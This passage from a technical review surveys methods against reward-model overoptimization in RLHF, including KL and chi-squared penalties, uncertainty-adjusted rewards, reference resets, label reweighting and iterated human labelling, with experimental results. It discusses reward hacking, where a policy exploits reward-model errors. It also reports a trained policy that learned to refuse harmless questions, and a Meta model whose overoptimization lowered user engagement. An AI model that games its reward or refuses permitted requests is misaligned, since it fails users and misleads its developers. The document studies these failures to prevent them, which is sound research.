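*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines μ and π₀ separately but assumes they are equal in its main proofs. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL-optimal policy's divergence from π₀ is at most 2R/λ. Its shortfall from the best policy is then at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the reward model's average squared error and C is the largest ratio π/π₀ for any policy π within that divergence.

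C can be very large. With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, the limit on the divergence is 40 nats. Even with a limit of 1 nat, a response that the starting policy writes once in 220,000 attempts could make up 10% of the trained policy's responses. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that KL is too weak to provide the pessimism needed to protect a policy when the data cover only some good responses.

Song and colleagues also show that a KL penalty's effect depends on which responses it is computed on. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, and its built-in KL regularization acts only on the responses in those pairs. DPO can therefore shift probability to responses outside the data without any penalty, and they prove that it needs data covering every possible policy. In their TL;DR experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model,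 adding a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. So whichever reference set a penalty uses, training needs to compute it on the policy's current responses.

### A stricter penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence:

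χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), with y drawn from π, minus 1

It averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so rare responses count for much more. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality links it directly to reward error:

average over π of |error| ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀) ) · √( average over π₀ of error² )

where "error" means the error in a response's reward relative to a typical response from π₀. The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away. KL gives no comparable guarantee.

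In the example with λ = 0.05 and a reward of 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength limits the increase to a factor of about 1 + 1/0.05 = 21, ignoring constants, so the overrated response would stay rarer than one in a million.

The same would happen to an equally rare response with thousands of labels. Huang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that π₀ generated the responses in the labelled pairs. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would then almost never appear in the data, so "rare" and "unlabelled" mean nearly the same thing. If other models generated the pairs, a chi-squared penalty would restrict the policy even more tightly to responses that are likely under π₀, instead of those the labels cover.

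Under this assumption, the guarantee is much stronger than for KL. The trained policy's shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks roughly as √(C/n), where n is the number of labelled pairs and C is now 1 plus the comparison policy's own chi-squared divergence. As with Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy, the labels need to cover only one good policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability.

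Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible responses. The starting policy writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs. One rare response is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The fourth response is also worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the labelled pairs, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, the KL-optimal policy at λ = 0.05 writes the worthless rare response 96% of the time. With their chi-squared penalty, the policy writes it less than 1% of the time and nearly always writes the safe response.

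Their method, χPO, adds the chi-squared penalty to DPO. The table gives percentage win rates on TL;DR for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Penalty strength | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO holds up far better with long training or a weak penalty. But at the same nominal strength it also keeps the policy much closer to π₀, so part of its advantage comes from a stronger penalty overall. At the usual DPO setting, in the top row, the two methods are indistinguishable.

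### Is the reward model accurate on the starting policy's outputs?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the assumption about who wrote the labelled pairs with one that a developer can test. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on a base policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. For a correlation of ρ, they prove that

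true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ²(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. If ρ = 0.7 and the proxy gain is 1, the formula guarantees an improvement as long as the chi-squared divergence is below 1.96. The policy above that writes a one-in-220,000 response 10% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.9, but its chi-squared divergence is about 2,200.

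This result requires the reward model to be accurate on π₀'s outputs, which a developer can check by asking people to label a sample of them. If the model's scores correlate well with those labels, samples from the SFT policy are a legitimate reference set, even if the reward model was trained on other models' answers. If the correlation is poor, the guarantee is weak or absent, however small the divergence.

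Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in an RLHF simulation where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The SFT policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. So either penalty can prevent a collapse if the developer chooses its strength using the true reward, which is normally unavailable.

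Average accuracy may also be insufficient if a few errors are extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the base model's responses. Suppose an overestimate of t points has a probability of about e^(−t²). The KL penalty for always producing such a response is then about λt², which eventually exceeds the gain of t. But if the probability is about 1/t³, the penalty is only about 3λ ln t, which grows more slowly than the gain. Some policies can then get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have the safer kind of error, but it warns that future ones might not.

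### An uncertainty-adjusted reward inside the KL objective

None of these penalties distinguishes between two equally rare responses with different amounts of evidence. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, do so by changing the reward and leaving the KL term alone. They treat the reward of each response as a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can shift that distribution towards low values but pays a cost of λ times the KL divergence from p. The worst case is

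r̃ = −λ log( average of exp(−r/λ), with r drawn from p )

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this simplifies to

r̃ = m − s² / (2λ)

The optimal policy is the same as before with r̃ in place of r.

In the earlier example, both rare responses had a predicted reward of 1. Suppose the overrated one has a standard deviation of 0.3 because the reward model has little evidence about it, while the well-labelled one has a standard deviation of 0.05. At λ = 0.05, their adjusted rewards are 0.1 and 0.975. The optimal policy would produce the overrated response less than once in 10 million samples and the well-labelled one about 75% of the time.

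The formula includes several existing rules for ensembles. As λ grows, r̃ approaches the average of the members' scores, and as λ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula matches the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance, except that developers usually tune the multiple separately.

Using the same λ for the KL penalty and the adversary is a simplification. Hahami and colleagues say the two have different roles and don't have to be equal. The KL objective also doesn't imply pessimism, because when they interpret it as Bayesian inference and average over the uncertain reward, they get m + s²/(2λ), which favors uncertain responses.

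The adjustment depends on a good estimate of s. AdvPO's score could serve as s, but the penalty would then grow with the square of the score. IBL's distance from SFT outputs would be harder to interpret as a standard deviation of the reward when other models wrote the labelled pairs. Hahami and colleagues present theory without experiments and stress that s has to reflect the reward model's real uncertainty. At λ = 0.05, a response with s = 1 loses 10 points, so an estimate of s that is somewhat too large could rule out good responses.

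### Fluency and variety

Even a perfect measure of reward uncertainty wouldn't do everything the KL penalty does. The divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of −log π₀(y | x) − H(π), with y drawn from π

The first part is large when the policy generates text that is unlikely under the starting policy, including garbled or ungrammatical text. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which falls when its responses become less varied, and this increases the divergence.

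A distance computed for each response separately doesn't account for how often the policy produces similar responses, so it can miss a habit like opening most replies with "Okay". If the share of replies that open this way rises from 1% to 60%, the KL divergence increases by about 2.1 nats. At λ = 0.05, the resulting penalty is only 0.1 points on average, so it discourages repetition but may not prevent it.

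He et al. provide some evidence from image generation. They applied the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the least trustworthy rewards, meaning those that the main reward ranked much higher than two other reward models did. The table compares this with penalizing every image, on one task that rewards legible text and one that rewards correct composition. Diversity is the average distance between images made from the same prompt, and was 21.84 before training.

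| KL penalty | Text: reward / diversity | Composition: reward / diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 19.37 | 0.94 / 15.91 |
| On every image | 0.86 / 21.32 | 0.81 / 21.73 |
| On uncertain images only | 0.91 / 19.89 | 0.95 / 19.98 |

The selective penalty kept nearly all of the reward but lost some diversity, which suggests that penalizing unreliable rewards alone doesn't preserve variety. However, the selective version also moved its reference policy during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. He and colleagues then added a bonus for good images that differed from the others, which raised diversity to 21.60 and 24.95. A developer who removes the KL penalty may therefore need another way to keep outputs varied, such as this bonus.

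### Whether a reliability penalty can replace KL

A penalty based on the labelled pairs, like AdvPO's, complements the KL penalty most clearly when models other than the SFT policy generated the responses, because it can then account for the factor π₀/μ, which the KL penalty leaves out. If the SFT policy generated them, the two penalties overlap much more, but AdvPO's metric still reflects how many labelled responses lie in each direction.

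IBL uses largely the same reference set as the KL penalty, so combining the two wouldn't correct a mismatch between the SFT policy and the labelled pairs. IBL could replace KL as a guard against reward hacking if its embedding separates harmful changes from harmless ones better than token probabilities do. The results don't settle whether it does, because IBL beats KL by a large margin on helpfulness prompts but only a small one on harmlessness prompts. IBL would also lack the KL penalty's entropy term.

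How BSPO relates to the KL penalty depends on which model wrote the labelled responses. If other models wrote them, the support test adds information about which tokens the reward model has seen. If the SFT policy wrote them, the test is a cruder form of the KL penalty, with no penalty above the threshold and a severe one below it. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, BSPO's gold reward kept rising at divergences where the gold reward of KL-penalized policies had begun to fall, so a strong KL penalty may be unnecessary for preventing reward errors. The support test also excludes much garbled text, because few garbled tokens are likely continuations, but it doesn't preserve variety.

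A developer who adds a reliability penalty therefore has reason to weaken the KL penalty instead of removing it. The KL penalty no longer has to be strong enough to prevent every reward error, and weakening it leaves the policy freer to adopt rare responses that the labels support.

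## Moving the reference set without new labels

A policy that trains for long enough can move outside any fixed reference set, and a penalty for distance from that set then holds back good changes along with bad ones. Some methods let the reference follow the policy instead. Without collecting new human labels, a developer can compare each response with the policy's own recent outputs or update the reference policy in the KL penalty, but both options rely on responses that people haven't judged. A third option, which uses only judged responses, is to give more weight to the old labelled pairs that resemble what the policy now writes.

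### A reward model that outputs a distribution

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, proposed a reward model (PURM) that gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, with a mean m and a standard deviation s, instead of a single score. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

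P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = average of σ(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean m⁺ − m⁻ and variance s⁺² + s⁻²

Training on ordinary labelled pairs is enough to produce the spread. Suppose the model wrongly scores the preferred response 2 points below the other on average. With almost no spread, it gives the actual label a probability of 12%. If the score difference z has a standard deviation of 3, the probability rises to about 28%, so training widens the distributions. When the model correctly scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the same widening would lower the probability from 88% to 72%, so training narrows them.

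PURM doesn't use s directly as its measure of uncertainty. It measures how much two reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

B = √( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

B is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. A response's uncertainty u is its average B with many other responses. The policy trains on m − λu, where the penalty weight λ is 10 and is separate from the KL strength.

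During reinforcement learning, those other responses come from the policy itself. PURM stores m and s for each response the policy generates. Once it has stored more than 100, it compares each new response with up to 1,000,000 of the latest ones. Sun and colleagues treat the stored distributions as samples from the data distribution, but no labelled response enters the reference set. If the policy starts to pad its answers, the padded answers enter the set too.

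### Overlap is not distance

The earlier methods penalize responses that are far from the reference set, whereas PURM penalizes a response more when its reward distribution overlaps more with those in the set. Sun and colleagues argue that a response with a wide reward distribution can still be "quite certain" if its mean is far from the others, because its rank is clear.

Suppose every stored response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens to new responses with the same standard deviation.

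| Mean reward | Overlap u | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −4.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| −4 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

The penalty widens the lead of the response with a mean of 4 over a typical one from 4 points to almost 13. If that response's high score is an error, the penalty makes the error more attractive. Even the response with a mean of −4 overtakes the typical one. Real stored distributions have different means, which weakens the effect, and high scores lose their advantage once the policy has filled the list with them. But a confident ranking can still be wrong, and overoptimization tends to produce unusually high scores.

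PURM also compares only two numbers per response, m and s, so a good answer and a padded one with the same values get the same penalty.

### What the PURM experiments tested

Sun and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets. On RewardBench, PURM chose the better response 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for the average of five standard models.

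They then reversed some of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the share of reversed labels approached half and fell beyond that, when most labels agreed on the reversed preference. An ensemble of five models did not show this pattern. PURM can therefore detect noisy labels, which distance from a reference set cannot do.

PURM also gave higher uncertainty to mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than to ordinary chat. The researchers measured this by averaging the overlap between responses within each dataset. A high value is a useful warning that the model separates those responses poorly, but the calculation doesn't compare them with the labelled pairs.

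The reinforcement learning test used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from Anthropic HH. GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen's answers with GPT-4o's on the test prompts. The starting model won 14.6% of the time.

| Reward | Highest win rate (%) | Step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1 | 640 |
| Five models, average score | 47.0 | 896 |
| Five models, lowest score | 50.3 | 896 |
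| Five models, average minus variance penalty | 47.8 | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7 | 960 |

The policy trained with the standard model learned to refuse harmless questions, such as how much alcohol a person can drink per day, while the PURM policy answered them. Using s as the penalty instead of overlap gave worse results, and setting λ to 0 gave roughly the results of the standard model, so the overlap penalty contributed. But the win rates have no error bars, and each is the peak of a curve measured on the test prompts. The experiment also had no gold score for each response, so it doesn't show whether u predicts reward error.

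It also doesn't test the moving window. The best PURM policy came after 960 steps. Unless the policy generated more than about 1,040 responses per step, the list would have discarded nothing by then, so the reference set may only have grown.

### Drift that a moving window misses

A moving reference set can catch a sudden jump but not steady drift, and overoptimization usually builds up over many small updates. Suppose we use an ordinary distance, and the policy's average embedding moves half a standard deviation in the same direction during each window. After ten windows, it is 5 standard deviations from a fixed reference set taken from the first window. But it is only 0.5 from a moving set that contains just the previous window, and that distance would still be 0.5 after a hundred windows.

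Keeping every window helps less than one might expect, because the drift widens the combined set. That set has a center of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.75, so the policy's distance is (5 − 2.25) / 1.75, or about 1.6. Mixing the first window equally with the latest gives a distance of only 1.1, because two separate clusters have a large combined spread.

A better safeguard is to keep the first window as a separate reference set, measure a response's distance from both the first and the recent window, and use the larger distance. The distance from the recent window shows jumps, and the distance from the first window shows accumulated drift. A developer could also pause training when the distance from the first window reaches a limit and check some responses. Both safeguards depend on the reward model being accurate on the first window. In the red wine example, the first window would contain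 long guides that no labeler had compared, so the labelled pairs would be a better fixed reference.

Adding the first window to PURM without changing its penalty would backfire, because the penalty shrinks as overlap falls. If all the reward distributions had the same width and their means drifted by half a standard deviation per window, the overlap after ten windows would be 0.97 with the previous window but only 0.04 with the first. At λ = 10, comparing with the first window instead of the previous one would cut the penalty from 9.7 to 0.4.

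### Updating the policy behind the KL penalty

The KL penalty can follow the policy in a similar way. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference policy during DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. Their hard update copies the current policy into the reference after a set number of steps. Their soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's at every step:

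reference ← α · policy + (1 − α) · reference

They often used α = 0.6. If the policy changes at a constant rate, the reference is never more than two steps behind it, so it limits how fast the policy changes but hardly limits how far it moves in total.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model trained on UltraFeedback, hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO, from 14.4% to 28.1% for IPO and from 14.2% to 16.5% for KTO. On Anthropic HH, GPT-4 also rated the updated versions higher than the standard ones at the same large divergences from the SFT policy. But a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with hard updates on TL;DR lost to plain DPO slightly more often than it won. These methods don't train against a separate reward model, so we can infer little from these results about how moving the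 reference affects the exploitation of one.

In reinforcement learning, the effect of repeated updates has a simple formula. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that if each round finds the KL-optimal policy and then makes it the next reference, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( t · r(x, y) / λ )

So t rounds at strength λ lead to the same policy as one round at strength λ/t. In the previous section's example, one kind of response started with probability 10⁻⁸ and was overrated by 1 point. At λ = 0.1, it makes up about 0.02% of responses after one round, 83% after two and more than 99.99% after three. It grows this much because the penalty, though at full strength in every round, measures only that round's change.

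Huang, Jiang and colleagues still have a good reason to recommend updating the reference. They construct a problem where the starting policy finds the best response at least once in six attempts, but standard training with a fixed reference makes that response extremely rare before it recovers. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. Repeated updates allow a strong penalty in each round, which prevents this collapse without limiting the final policy. However, they measure success by the same reward that the policy trains on, so their proofs don't cover errors in that reward.

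### Rewards checked by rule and rewards learned from labels

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for longer by using reference resets, which are also part of its ProRL method. Programs checked the model's answers to mathematics, coding, science and logic problems. As training continued, the KL term came to dominate the objective and slowed learning, even though its weight was only 0.0001. NVIDIA then replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, usually after validation results had worsened or stopped improving. When the first run became unstable at the end, a reset with no other changes let the scores rise again. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new data or more samples per problem, so the final gains can't be attributed to resets alone.

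Resets are safer in this setting because the reward stays just as accurate when the policy moves away from a set of labelled responses. A correct answer is still correct however unusual the reasoning is. The validation problems also have checkable answers, so the developer can see whether a reset has helped. With a learned reward, the developer can't tell this from validation scores, because overoptimization raises them too.

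Programs can still miss faults. In NVIDIA's third run, the model began to repeat answers without stopping, and the team had to add a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that training on rule-based mathematics rewards can make a policy focus too much on the required format.

Resets can also narrow what a policy writes. *ARMOR* (2026) used the best policy so far as the reference and found that the KL penalty still didn't make training both stable and productive, because it does little to stop the policy from abandoning valid kinds of response. A policy that drops half of what its reference writes has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.7 nats. After ten such rounds, it would keep about a thousandth of the original range.

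Resets aren't always harmful with a learned reward, though. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resets on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold model as the judge. In one run, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. *Gradient Regularization* suggests that resets help because they lead to policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly, and the reward model was more accurate for such policies. Its theory covers errors that appear as sharp peaks in the reward, but not broad regions where the reward is too high.

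A few resets can therefore help when the reward is learned, but the risk grows with each one. Before each reset, the developer would need evidence that the reward model is still accurate on the policy's current responses.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues combined the moving KL reference with a way to retrain the reward model for the current policy using the original labels. They multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

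w = [ π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) ] / [ π₀(y⁺ | x) π₀(y⁻ | x) ]

π₀ is the policy that generated the labelled pairs, and π is the current policy. A pair that π is three times as likely as π₀ to generate counts three times as much. The chance that people prefer one response to the other doesn't depend on which policy generated them, so it cancels out of the weight. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from π, as long as π₀ could have generated everything that π generates.

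This average can rest on very few pairs. A common measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n if all n pairs have the same weight, and is close to 1 if one pair has nearly all the weight. Suppose the old policy wrote plain answers 80% of the time and formatted ones 20% of the time, and the current policy has reversed those shares. A plain response then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a formatted one has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A pair of formatted responses has a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, but only 4% of the pairs are of this kind. For 100,000 labelled pairs, n_eff is about 9,500.

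The effective sample size falls as the chi-squared divergence between the policies grows. If both responses in each pair are independent draws and the divergence is the same for every prompt, then in a large dataset

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀))²

The policy in the previous section with a chi-squared divergence of about 2,200 would need nearly 5 million labelled pairs for each effective pair. A developer can therefore tell from a falling n_eff that the labels no longer represent the policy's responses. A rolling window of the policy's own outputs can't be used this way, because it stays full however far the policy has moved.

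Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the reweighted reward model that grows in proportion to the largest weight. To limit the weights, they cap each ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and even a pair that the current policy is e⁴⁰ times less likely to write than the policy that generated it keeps a weight of about 0.96. Because the weights are nearly equal, the effective sample size stays close to the full dataset, but retraining hardly adapts the reward model to the current policy.

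The full method still did well. Across three runs on TL;DR, ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries. Retraining the reward model once raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%. But in a single-run comparison, moving the KL reference alone reached 67.5%, and also retraining the reward model once reached only 68.6%, so most of the gain in that comparison came from the reference. The rest could come from training a second reward model with different random errors, which would make it harder for the policy to keep exploiting the first model's mistakes. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the published comparisons don't include it.

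Their clearest evidence for reweighting is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where they used the full weights. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the reweighted one was more accurate near the new policy. In two dimensions, the old data still included many points near the new policy. Long responses differ in far more ways, so their probability ratios are usually much more extreme.

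The method also requires the probability of every labelled response under the policy that generated it. Public datasets with responses from dozens of models rarely include these probabilities, although a fitted behavior policy like BSPO's could provide estimates. Even exact probabilities wouldn't help in the red wine example. Reweighting could give more weight to the longest labelled answers, but it wouldn't add any data on whether people like the guides.

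## Refreshing the reference set with new human labels

In the red wine example, asking people to compare some long guides would supply the missing evidence. Developers collect such labels in rounds, each time sampling pairs of responses from the current policy, having people label them, retraining the reward model and continuing to train the policy. The reference set also changes with each round, but unlike a rolling window of the policy's own outputs, it adds only responses that people have judged.

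### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues called this loop iterated online RLHF in 2022. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the labelled pairs. A policy trained to earn high scores can supply such responses. In each round they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model, then a new policy. They deployed several RLHF models at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied.

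Bai and colleagues also checked that the benefit didn't come only from having more data. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and another on the same number of comparisons split evenly among the original model, the rejection-sampling models and the RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. However, the later labels may also have been better, since Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project.

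Good responses remained hard to rank even after the reward model had trained on them. The final reward model chose the preferred response in 74% of held-out pairs from the original model, 70% from the rejection-sampling models and 67% from the RLHF models. Its training data included responses from all three sources, so a simple test of whether a response resembled that data would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

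*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, describes collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive RLHF versions. It warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes, so Meta gathered new preferences with the latest models before each round of training. The two responses in a pair came from different model variants. Meta also kept using public preference data from other models, because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

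When Meta fine-tuned its third RLHF version only on the best samples from the second, the new version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. Those samples were examples for the policy to imitate, not labelled pairs, but developers also have to decide whether to keep old labels when they collect new ones.

### Reward accuracy before and after each batch

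*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, reports how much a new batch of labels helps. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At each stage, Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all the labels collected so far. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model agreed with annotators who judged replies in existing conversations.

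| Latest batch in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The reward models were right 56 to 62% of the time on batches they had not trained on, and 72 to 75% on batches they had. These ranges are close to those Dai and colleagues found for unsupported and supported responses in the BSPO experiments. Adding new batches didn't reduce accuracy on old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent.

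Policy drift can't explain the whole gap, because each batch also included new user conversations. Memorization could account for part of the gap if the test pairs overlapped with the training pairs.

Collecting new labels regularly didn't prevent overoptimization either. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta then began to treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning sign. Engagement is a poor measure of whether a response is good for the user, but the annotators' preferences were meant to predict it, so the drop is still evidence of overoptimization.

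The prompts need refreshing as well. In a chat, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so it changes when the policy does. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint on conversations with either the latest model or earlier ones, and training on the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

### Pooling the rounds or keeping only the latest

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a simulation to test the main design choices. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, and the gold model labelled them. A new proxy was trained on the labels, and the policy was then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps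 with a very weak KL penalty. Most versions were run with eight random seeds.

The proxy was trained on one of three sets: all the pairs so far, only the latest pairs, or a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. Training on all the pairs gave the highest gold reward, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero with all three training sets.

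The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest pairs, so most of the advantage of pooling came from having four times as many labels, not from the variety of policies behind them. Old labels are still worth keeping for that reason, since the developer has already paid for them. With the smaller proxies, averaging the scores or weights of proxies from different rounds didn't work as well as pooling the data, though averaging scores came close with the larger ones.

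The simulation lacks an important control, a proxy trained on 4,000 pairs that all came from the SFT policy. The first round also used only 1,000 pairs, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that proxies needed in Gao and colleagues' simulation, so the first-round collapse may have been due as much to the small dataset as to the source of the responses. Bai and colleagues' equal-sized comparison helps make up for the missing control.

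In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on labels simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version collected every pair from the starting policy. Another switched to the latest policy every 25,600 labels and retrained on the pooled data, and a third updated both the policy and its learned reward model after every 64 labels. With the same number of labels, the two versions that used newer policies did much better than the one that kept sampling from the starting policy.

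Even with fresh labels, the third version's win rate collapsed after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The constant contains no information about preferences, so at least some of the collapse probably came from the training algorithm rather than from errors in the reward.

### Where to restart the policy

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, restarting every round from the SFT policy was most reliable. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, a policy that overoptimized in the first two rounds couldn't recover because its responses had become too uniform for further training to help much. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement,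 but it didn't match the SFT restart or fix the worst runs.

Restarting from the SFT model also keeps the old labels useful. During training, the restarted policy again produces the kinds of responses that the early rounds covered, so the reward model has to remain accurate on them.

With pooled data and SFT restarts, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed in every round, but the gains levelled off after the third and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the overall distributions of proxy and gold scores, which matched better in later rounds but still moved apart at high KL divergences in every round. The comparison doesn't pair the two scores for each response, so a proxy that gave the right distribution of scores to the wrong responses would look accurate.

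In theory, the rounds of labelling can stop when people's labels on the outputs of a policy trained against the reward model would produce the same reward model again. Wolf and colleagues point out that this may not happen quickly, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy.

### Adding new labels to M_D

None of these experiments used AdvPO, IBL or BSPO. The updates below come from each method's formulas, and no experiment has tested them.

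AdvPO's matrix M_D is a sum over labelled responses, so a new round adds one term for each:

M_D ← M_D + Σ eeᵀ

Suppose M_D is diagonal with an entry of 1 in some direction, and b = 1. A response of length 1 in that direction has an uncertainty of √(1/1) = 1. If people label eight such responses, the entry rises to 1 + 8 = 9 and the uncertainty falls to √(1/9) = 1/3. Reducing it to 1/9 would take another 72 labelled responses.

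The uncertainty falls by the same amount whichever responses people prefer. If people reject all eight, responses like these still become familiar, and the penalty on them shrinks. Low scores from the retrained reward model must then discourage them, and the new labels provide the evidence for those scores.

Like the original matrix, the update can overstate what the labels establish. If the eight responses form four pairs, and the two responses in each pair have identical embeddings, a matrix built from differences wouldn't change. If people instead compare each of the eight with a response whose embedding is zero in that direction, the sum of squared differences also grows by 8. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same p(1 − p) weight as Ono and colleagues. That weight is at most 0.25, so the entry would rise to at most 3 and the uncertainty would fall no lower than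 0.58.

### Re-embedding the old responses

Adding new terms to an old M_D works only if the encoder, the part of the reward model that produces the embeddings, hasn't changed. Retraining the encoder can change what each direction represents. In the earlier two-entry example, M_D had 100 and 4 on its diagonal because most labelled responses were at (1, 0). Suppose retraining swaps the two directions. With the old matrix, the uncertainty for common responses, now at (0, 1), would rise from 0.1b to 0.5b, and the uncertainty for rare ones would fall from 0.5b to 0.1b.

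When the encoder changes, the developer has to run every old labelled response through the new one and rebuild M_D from the start. This takes less compute than a training pass over the same data, but it requires the responses themselves. Someone who has only a published M_D can add to it while the encoder stays fixed, but can't convert it to a new encoder.

Freezing the encoder avoids the problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes training only a final reward layer on a frozen Gemma 2 model, with new labels arriving in batches of 50. But the final layer can't learn about a feature that the embedding misses, such as whether a citation is real.

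At the other extreme, Asghari and colleagues would update their reward model 3,125 times for 200,000 labels, which is too often to re-embed the whole reference set after each update. They estimate uncertainty with 100 small networks on top of the encoder. These networks keep training as labels arrive, so there is no stored matrix to go out of date.

### Re-estimating the mean and covariance

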